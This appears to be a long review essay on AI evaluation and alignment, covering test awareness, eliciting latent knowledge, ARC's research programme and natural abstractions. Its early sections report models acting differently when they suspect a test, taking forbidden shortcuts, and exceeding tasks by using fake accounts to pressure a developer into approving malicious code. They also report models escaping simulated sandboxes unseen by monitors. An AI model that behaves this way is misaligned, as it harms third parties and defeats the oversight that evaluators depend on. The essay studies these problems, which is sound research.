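The main objection today to relying on behaviour comes from test awareness, which means that a model represents its current situation as an evaluation. A capable model may recognise that it is in a test. If it behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, its behaviour is weak evidence about what it will do when it thinks otherwise.

Test awareness is easiest to count when a model states it in its answers or written reasoning. Such awareness was already making some test results unreliable in October 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the developer, Anthropic, describes its tests of the model. Anthropic had put the model in scenarios that tempted it towards blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model so often said it was being tested that Anthropic didn't publish the full results,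 because it didn't trust them to represent what the model would do in a real case. Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness in the later Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

The number of such remarks depends partly on a model's wording. According to the web page *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and less to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

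Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the highest rate so far of considering whether it is under evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that it did so in 96% of runs in one test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, described its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The 96% figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was under evaluation, and other tests might give a very different rate.

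Anthropic's own system card for Mythos 5.2 reports a different measure, which includes awareness of being tested that the model never mentions. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit using tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

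A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. 凤凰网 also reports that recent models are better than older ones at leaving a given subct out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The models UK AISI had tested before could only do this with problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can reason that much without writing it down could easily recognise a test in the same way.

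### What the rates say about behaviour elsewhere

Suppose a model takes a share p of its tests to be tests, and a share q of its real tasks to be tests as well. Suppose it misbehaves at rate b when it thinks it is in a test and at rate u when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between tests and real use, the rate of misbehaviour in real use exceeds the rate in tests by

(p − q)(u − b).

The published rates of test awareness are at best estimates of p. A high p is harmless if q is just as high, because a model that suspects a test everywhere will behave in real use as it does in tests. It is also harmless if u and b are equal, because then the model behaves the same whatever it suspects. UK AISI's figure of 96% is a reason to measure q, u and b, but it doesn't by itself show that the model behaves worse in real use.

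peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, estimated something close to u − b. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with added safeguards against misuse. peralice gave it a task that offered a forbidden shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The true difference for Fable 5.2 may be larger than 27 points, since the model might have suspected a test in some runs without the added line. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, tried only the one change to the prompt that had been most revealing in earlier experiments, and calls the result very tentative.

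The difference can also go the other way. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

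Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people who were part of the test. Mythos 5 was right that it was in a test, but it was wrong about what the test contained and did harm in line with that mistake.

The incident poses a problem for the idea that beliefs can be inferred from behaviour, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, strong models' statements predicted their actions, but here the two conflicted. Mythos 5 may not have believed that the people were real, in which case it had a wrong picture of the world, or it may have believed this and attacked anyway, in which case it had a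 wrong goal. The attacks fit both explanations, and a developer would want to fix the two problems differently.

XenoSpectrum reports a similar dispute between Anthropic and UK AISI, which both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated.

### Can more realistic tests restore the evidence?

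Defenders of behavioural testing reply that this is a fault in the tests that evaluators can fix. If tests look like ordinary work, a model can't treat them differently, and p − q shrinks towards zero. Developers can also try to reduce u − b. cheema notes that Anthropic, in its published principles for Claude, asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Researchers can check whether a model does so by telling it that it is in a test, as peralice did, or by altering its internal representation of being tested.

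Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing around it is real. Mythos 5 shows why, because one might have dismissed the same sort of reasoning as harmless in a sealed simulation.

The most realistic evidence comes from real use, such as Zhang's 8,600 coding sessions, where nobody had to fool the agents into thinking that the work was real. But somebody has to notice the misbehaviour, and this is getting harder. 凤凰网 describes an experiment in which UK AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier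 models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

The situations that developers most want to know about are also rare in real use. Millions of ordinary coding sessions may never give a model a good opportunity to blackmail someone or seize control of a server, so evaluators have to stage these situations, and a model can recognise a staged crisis more easily than a staged bug fix. The trouble with Haiku 4.5 arose in such scenarios. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

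Making a staged crisis more convincing can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. UK AISI had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, as it normally did in its security tests at the time. It no longer does so by default, which protects outsiders but probably makes the tests easier for a model to recognise.

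## The view that the gap is a central danger

A behavioural test is useful only if the people running it can tell a good result from a bad one. The second view holds that telling them apart will get harder as machines become more capable, because a machine may understand things that its overseers can't see or have no concepts for. It could then pursue a goal that no longer means what they intended, or produce wrong results that look right to them.

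### When a goal loses its meaning

Programmers have to define a machine's goal using concepts that the machine may later drop from its model of the world. The standard account of this problem is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Then it switches to quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in its new model, which may not include them at all, so the agent can no longer use the goal to decide what to do. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent has to translate its goal into the new concepts before it can plan again.

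Diamonds became the usual example because they have an exact definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a reference page on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical program with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the programmers don't have to convey any complicated human values. In LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, they build the program around the atomic physics of 1900. If the program discovers that the real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, its goal will still refer to carbon atoms as basic objects, but its model of the world will no longer contain such objects.

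To find carbon, a chemist who already knows what the programmers meant would look for nuclei with six protons. Ontology identification is the problem of getting a machine to do the same by itself, so that it keeps pursuing the same facts in the world when its way of representing them changes. The programmers have to solve this problem in advance, possibly for physics that nobody has discovered yet.

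De Blanc tested one method on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for a map from the new cells to the old ones, and another map back, that would let each model predict what happens in the other. Translating a new cell into the old model, taking a step there and translating back should give nearly the same probabilities as taking the step in the new model. The two models should also agree about what the agent sees.

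The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second cell with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and it split the new middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. If c is this map and U gives the value of each old cell, the value of a new cell x is U(c(x)), averaged where c is uncertain. The agent should therefore walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

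This goal was easy because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If the goal had been the old third cell, the same map would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. It is far from clear that the programmers would have wanted that. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

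Programmers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises the numbers on its reward input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. Programmers care about what happens in the world, and an agent whose goal is defined by a signal may tamper with that signal.

### Two pictures behind one video

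A person and a machine may share only what a camera shows them. Let Ω be the set of all possible videos. The person's world-model has a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution P over those histories, and a function O that maps each history to the video it would produce. The machine's world-model has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and function O′, but its videos come from the same set Ω. The person's model might contain rigid objects and trees, while the machine's contains small parts that join and separate, and unfamiliar categories for plants.

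To answer a person's question as intended, the machine should work out from the video which of its own histories are likely, translate these into human histories with a map c from S′ to S, and read off the answer. There is also a shortcut. The machine can take one of its histories s′, calculate the video O′(s′), and work out what a person would conclude from that video. This gives a different map,

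c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The two maps agree as long as the video accurately shows what happened. Suppose someone has hacked the camera to show a cat in an empty room. The map c translates this history as "the camera is hacked", while c* translates it as "there is a cat", just as it would if the cat were real.

The shortcut may also be easier to learn. It needs a model of how people interpret videos, whereas c has to connect every human concept with whatever the machine uses in its place and could be very complicated.

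### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a research programme around this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and mechanical devices too complicated for people to operate. A neural network called the predictor takes a camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best score.

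Some action sequences score well because they put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. Suppose an honest plan has a 95% chance of keeping the diamond, while a plan that fakes the image is certain to show a diamond on camera. A search for the best-looking video will choose the fake, although nobody gave the system a motive to deceive. Extra cameras would make faking harder, but Christiano and colleagues would rather not rely on them, because the owner would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

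The predictor must represent the fake somehow, or it could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. The predictor may not represent where the diamond is, since predicting a looped recording doesn't require information about whether a thief came. But if the reporter can reliably answer whether the camera shows what is in the room, the system can reject any plan for which the answer is no.

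The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answers, in the hope that it will then answer harder questions correctly. To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

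A direct translator is a reporter that implements the map c: it finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and gives the matching value in human terms. A human simulator is a reporter that implements the shortcut c*: it uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

### Why training cannot choose between them

The difference is easy to see in a vault where the only facts are whether the diamond is present and whether the camera is faked. The image shows a diamond if the diamond is present or the camera is faked. Both reporters must answer "Is the diamond there?"

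| Diamond | Camera | Image | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Sound | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Sound | Empty stand | No | No |
| Present | Faked | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Faked | Diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer correctly whenever the camera is sound, so if every training case has a sound camera, their scores give no reason to prefer either. They disagree only when the diamond is gone and the camera is faked, which is the case the owner needs the reporter for.

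The human simulator fails here even if the person it simulates knows about fakes. Suppose this person thinks that the diamond is present 90% of the time and that one camera in a thousand is faked. After seeing a diamond on the screen, they should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001), or about 99.99%, sure that it is there. That confidence is sensible for an ordinary camera, but the vault's AI searches for plans that look good, so the plans it chooses could involve a faked camera far more often than one time in a thousand.

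Errors in the training data make the problem worse. Suppose that in 1% of the training cases a thief takes the diamond and fakes the camera footage without anyone noticing. People will label the diamond as present in those cases. The human simulator will match all the labels and the direct translator only 99% of them, so training will favour the reporter that copies the mistakes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved general versions of both results in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Their theorems concern agents that always choose the best policy for their objective, however conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the outcome depends on whether the training method favours some of these agents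 over others. A method that favours none may produce an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator.

The theorem about perfect feedback doesn't show how often the bad outcome would occur. It also doesn't rule out that developers could avoid this outcome by favouring one reporter over another because of how it works inside. But the theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem would remain even if every ontology mismatch disappeared.

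*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), argues that a "human simulator" may be a reporter that learned to reason from the video much as a person would, because that was easier than learning to read the predictor. Such a reporter is not trying to please people, although the term can suggest that it is. It gets hard questions wrong because its reasoning isn't good enough, and giving it a better goal would not help.

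### Better answers to train on

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation where it would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool another person who is watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a human could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits the ninth, while the observer checks only three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will get this case wrong, but one that simulates someone patient enough to check all hundred would match every label. It would fail only when the AI exploited something no human understands, such as an obscure way to corrupt a memory chip.

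Developers could also use AI assistants to teach people more about the world before they label anything, but cost is a problem. Gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors, may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than science does. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train. They want a method that adds little to the cost of training, because otherwise developers might not use it. On a limited budget, the assistants might not be able to teach people everything the predictor knows. A reporter could then pass by simulating the best-informed person the budget allows.

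A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the changes to a person's world-model that would most improve their predictions, and have people use the resulting model. This could bring back the original problem. The model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people using it could predict every frame of the video without being able to tell whether the diamond was there.

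### Penalising the wrong reporter

If the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers in training, developers can still try to select the direct translator by penalizing some feature of how the human simulator works that the direct translator lacks.

A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, which only needs a dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people reason. But the dictionary grows with the predictor while the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, so with a large enough predictor the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two. For example, if the predictor represents the world as physical fields, a dictionary for counting the people in a room may have to translate fields into atoms, then molecules, then bodies.

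A penalty on computation time has a similar problem. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the direct translator may have to read many of them to answer even a simple question. But it can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, whereas the human simulator has to reason from the video afresh. Christiano and colleagues think that well-chosen hard training questions might make this advantage decisive. Their counterexample is that the questions people can label may never be hard enough, and they leave the matter open.

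Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to calculate the theft before it can calculate what the camera will show afterwards, so a direct translator could stop early, while a human simulator needs the finished video. Developers could penalise reporters that rely on late calculations. In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if no one can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still uncertain. A reporter that stops as soon as it can settle either what the owner will believe or whether the diamond will be safe will finish before the direct translator, and it will answer that the diamond is safe.

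A direct translator also depends on the details of one particular predictor, and it would produce gibberish if someone rearranged the predictor's variables. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with many predictors. Penalising this versatility might discourage human simulators, but one could avoid the penalty by first checking whether it has the expected predictor and answering nonsense if it doesn't. The check takes little computation if the predictor follows simple rules, as a simulation of physics might.

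Finally, developers could compare a reporter's answers across similar scenes. If two scenes had almost the same actions and video, but the reporter mentioned tampering only in the one where a person could have noticed it, this would suggest that it was simulating a person. To escape detection, a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of scenes, which might take more work than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could still escape detection, but they admit that their argument is far from conclusive.

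These counterexamples all describe imaginary networks, and they vary in strength. The counterexample to penalising complexity assumes little more than a very large predictor with unfamiliar concepts. The ones about computation time and consistency depend on guesses about which calculations are hard, and a better choice of training questions might rule them out.

### Objections from logic

Some critics argue that even a genuine translator could learn the wrong translation. A translator is a dictionary that links human words to things inside the predictor, and training rewards any dictionary that makes people's answers true. A large predictor allows many such dictionaries. Suppose it has a million internal features, each on or off at random regardless of whether the diamond is present. With 20 labelled scenes, each feature has about a one in a million chance of matching all the labels, so about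 one will match by chance. If the dictionary can also use whether two features are equal, it has about 500 billion pairs to choose from, and nearly half a million of those will match. Training could therefore link the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of something unrelated, such as eggs.

More labels would soon rule out coincidences like these, but not a dictionary constructed to agree with people. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of statements in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know procedures for building one. A reporter could therefore predict what people would say about the vault, then construct an interpretation of the predictor that makes those statements "true" in a sense that has nothing to do with the diamond.

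Christiano and colleagues have a reply to this. They give several signs that a model knows a fact, and one is that some feature of its computation tracks the fact and the model predicts better as a result. The egg feature fails that test because it isn't what makes the predictions about the diamond accurate. This explains what would make a dictionary correct, but not how to train a reporter to find it. The critics propose training reporters to imitate interpretability experts, who study how the predictor works, and tracking each of the predictor's concepts from when it first forms. Such a reporter would copy the experts' systematic errors, but it would at least have to take the predictor's structure into account.

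Another objection is that a full solution would be implausibly powerful. Suppose a method takes a set of labelled easy cases and produces a reporter that never wrongly answers yes and gets at least one new case right. The developers could add that case to the labels and run the method again. By repeating this enough times, they could seemingly get correct answers to every question, including those that depend on human values, from a few labels about plain facts.

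Suppose, for instance, that a robot surgeon can turn a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs would look healthy, but its molecules would have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth, and it would starve. Nobody would mind if the surgeon did the same to a diamond. To flag only the dog's case, a reporter would need information about what people value in dogs, and labels on easy cases don't seem to contain it.

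Proponents of this argument concede that it isn't a proof. A reporter could improve forever without learning everything. For example, it might learn in each round to handle videos with one more blank frame at the end, and never learn anything about faked cameras. The new labels would also be uncertain. If each were 99% likely to be right and the errors were independent, the chance that a hundred of them were all right would be only 37%. The reporter could also answer that a case is unclear, and a vault that acts only on a clear yes could protect the diamond without settling every strange case. At most, then, the argument rules out a method with perfect guarantees about everything, which is much more than protecting the diamond requires.

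Some questions may also have no right answer in the machine's terms. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in one's world-model. Christiano and colleagues discuss people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and who question an AI that models disease in terms of viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that these people call miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, it should answer that there was no miasma.

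They limit the problem to questions with clear answers and think there is a good chance this would be enough for safety. People who remain safe and free to learn can come to understand the machine's other concepts later. This assumes that any serious threat to them will show up in terms they already understand.

### The worst-case standard

Rejecting a method because of one imaginable failure may be too strict. Real networks might never develop the strange predictors in the counterexamples, especially if capable systems tend to learn much the same concepts as people. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit behind the 2021 report, accepts that its approach may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models. In return, its researchers can consider many ideas on paper in the time it would take to test one by experiment. Christiano and colleagues also worry that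 a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another.

The standard makes sense for anyone who wants a guarantee, but it doesn't help estimate how likely the danger is, because a counterexample counts equally whether its probability is one in two or one in a million. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Researchers who train probes on the activations of real networks have begun to study this experimentally.

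The report expressed optimism about its approach. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50% and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives that ARC no longer pursues. By then ARC preferred mechanistic anomaly detection. Normally, the predicted image shows a diamond because the predictor expects a diamond to be in front of the camera. If developers could explain how this works inside the network, they could flag any case where the predictor produced the same image for a different reason. They might not need a complete translation between the predictor's concepts and their own.

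This idea has stalled too. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher's personal account of ARC's programme, reports that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now concentrates on the more basic task of predicting what a network will do from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones.

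The same account illustrates the approach with a sum. Every whole number up to 2³⁰ is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, the usual estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. ARC's approach starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and treats the 1,000 results as information about those numbers only, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Similarly, when a model behaves well in 1,000 tests, an evaluator with no independent reason to expect good behaviour learns little from those tests about the cases where the model might behave differently.

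For simple networks with random weights, ARC has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on samples. Trained networks are harder, because training gives their weights a structure that the method has to take into account. According to the 2026 account, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind.

Critics have doubted that the plan can work. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, argued that no one could explain everything about a large network, so the method would need a way to select the parts worth explaining, and nobody knew of one. A later reply says that the plan has become much more concrete and no longer seems to need this step. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique from 2026, describes the target as catastrophic failures too rare to appear in testing, which is a broader aim than getting a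 reporter to tell the truth about a diamond.

Other researchers still work directly with the distinction between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under a range of evaluators, from less to more reliable, and telling it which standard applies. After training, developers would ask it to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator, more reliable than any used in training. In the vault example, this would be like training the reporter with one camera, then two, then three, and finally asking for the answer that perfect observation would give. The reporter might then read the predictor directly, but it might instead simulate a person with a great many cameras, which would fit the training data just as well.

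Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, gives a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) presents ARC's work as a backup for that case. The plan requires that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. At present, people have to run GPT-5.6 and count to find out how often it will solve a simple kind of maths problem, because nobody can work this out from its weights.

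Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

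## The view that capable systems come to share one picture

Several of Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples depend on a machine that represents the world with concepts very unlike ours. If the vault's predictor had a variable for the diamond, as a person does, a direct translator would need only a short dictionary. On the third view, we should expect the predictor to have such a variable, because capable systems that learn about the same world will end up with much the same concepts.

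### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He starts with the physics of balls bouncing around in a box without losing energy. Even slight uncertainty about where the balls started soon makes their positions unpredictable, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone predicting how the box affects something far away needs only those three numbers. Similarly, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the angle the gear has turned through.

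Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. "Abstractability" means that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. "Human-compatibility" means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, such as trees and cars. "Convergence" means that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same summaries. If all three are true, developers could specify human concepts precisely and expect a machine to have them already, which would solve much of the problem of ontology identification.

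One argument for the hypothesis is that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. They could hardly do this if the word might refer to any arrangement of matter, so they must already have a fairly short list of candidate meanings, and it must be similar to the speaker's.

Wentworth also points to science, where controlling perhaps a dozen variables out of billions is enough to make a sled's speed predictable. A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that this supports "useful" abstractions but not "unique" ones. Several different sets of short summaries may work equally well. For example, the Micronesian navigators who imagine a motionless canoe reach the same islands as sailors with charts. Another commenter expected the hypothesis to hold better for trees than for justice, because our concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while our concept of justice also depends on human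 instincts and history.

Wentworth answered that minds need not use all the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he thinks natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have concepts that differ only slightly. If he is right and honesty is a natural abstraction, a machine couldn't have a concept of "honest" that is almost but not quite the human one. But honesty, like justice, may not be a natural abstraction.

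### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved conditions under which one agent's concept can always be translated into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob each observe two separate parts of a gas, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable. Alice's is the temperature, and Bob's could be any variable that accounts for everything the two parts have in common.

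Temperature meets two conditions here. Once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. She can also work out the temperature from either part alone, which they call redundancy. A variable that meets both conditions is a "natural latent", and anyone who knows Bob's variable can then calculate Alice's.

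The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that the temperature equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Bob's variable accounts for everything the two parts share, so once its value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Bob's variable therefore allows only one temperature.

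No weaker condition would be enough. Bob could use the complete details of X₁ as his hidden variable, or those of X₂. If Alice couldn't calculate her concept from one of these parts alone, it would be undetermined when Bob chose that part. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately, as they usually do in practice.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a translation is easy to find. If Bob tracks every molecule, he has to average over all of them to get Alice's temperature, and the translation for a large predictor could be similarly long. The theorem also doesn't show that a given human concept is a natural latent, and many sets of observations have no natural latent.

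### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The current debate about whether real networks converge began with a 2024 paper by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover more and more of the world behind them.

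Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect capable networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations will work for a network that must do many tasks than for one that does a single task. A network that only separates photos of beaches from photos of forests could rely on colour, but colour would not help it count people or judge distances. Large networks are also more likely to find the best available solution, whereas small ones may each reach a different approximation. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions, which should keep large networks from using their spare capacity to develop elaborate representations of their own. A theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a world-model would not establish this hypothesis, which also requires the models to be alike.

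They add a mathematical argument about an idealised world, in which every event has its own distinct picture and its own distinct word. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to judge whether they occurred close together in time. It does best if the inner product of its activations for observations a and b (multiply them number by number and add up the results) equals, up to a constant,

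log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If red and orange each make up 1% of observations and the pair has a probability of 0.1%, the value is log 10, or about 2.3. One network could learn this from pictures and another from words, and both would get the same number, because each picture and each word corresponds to exactly one event.

Real sensors don't satisfy this assumption, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the numbers match across senses because of it. Huh and colleagues accept the limitation, noting that no description conveys everything about watching a total solar eclipse and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. They expect networks to converge only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information. In support, language and vision models agreed more about a set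 of images when the captions were more detailed.

### How to measure similarity

Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each one relates different inputs. If a photo of a wolf and a photo of a dog produce similar activations in one network, researchers check whether the same is true in the other. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the numbers have no common order and one network may produce more of them than the other.

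Mutual nearest neighbours is a measure that uses only which inputs are closest. For each of n inputs, the researcher lists the k inputs that each network places nearest to it, then calculates what share of the two lists overlaps. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the lists for input i in networks A and B, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues used this measure to compare vision models trained only on images with language models trained only on text. The inputs were 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and k was 10. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1.

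Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, because each input on the first network's list has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the second's. A score of 0.16 means that the networks share an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The relationship is clearly real, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

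Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also takes account of how similar the inputs are. For each network, the researcher makes a table K whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their activations. Adjusting the table so that every row and column averages zero gives K̄. The score is

CKA = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖),

where the top line multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their overall sizes. It equals 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

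### Agreement by chance

Large networks can get high CKA scores without having anything in common. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give the average score after randomly shuffling one network's inputs as √(r_A r_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and r_A and r_B are the networks' effective dimensions (roughly, the number of independent directions in which their activations vary). With 1,024 inputs, the average is about 0.01 if each network has ten effective dimensions and 0.50 if each has 512. A trend towards higher scores in wider networks may therefore reflect only their width.

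Depth causes a similar problem. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. A network with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores is likely to be higher than the best of 50.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects. They shuffled the captions so that each image had the wrong one, found the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. The threshold τ is the level that these best scores exceed only about 5% of the time. They then rescaled each real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ.

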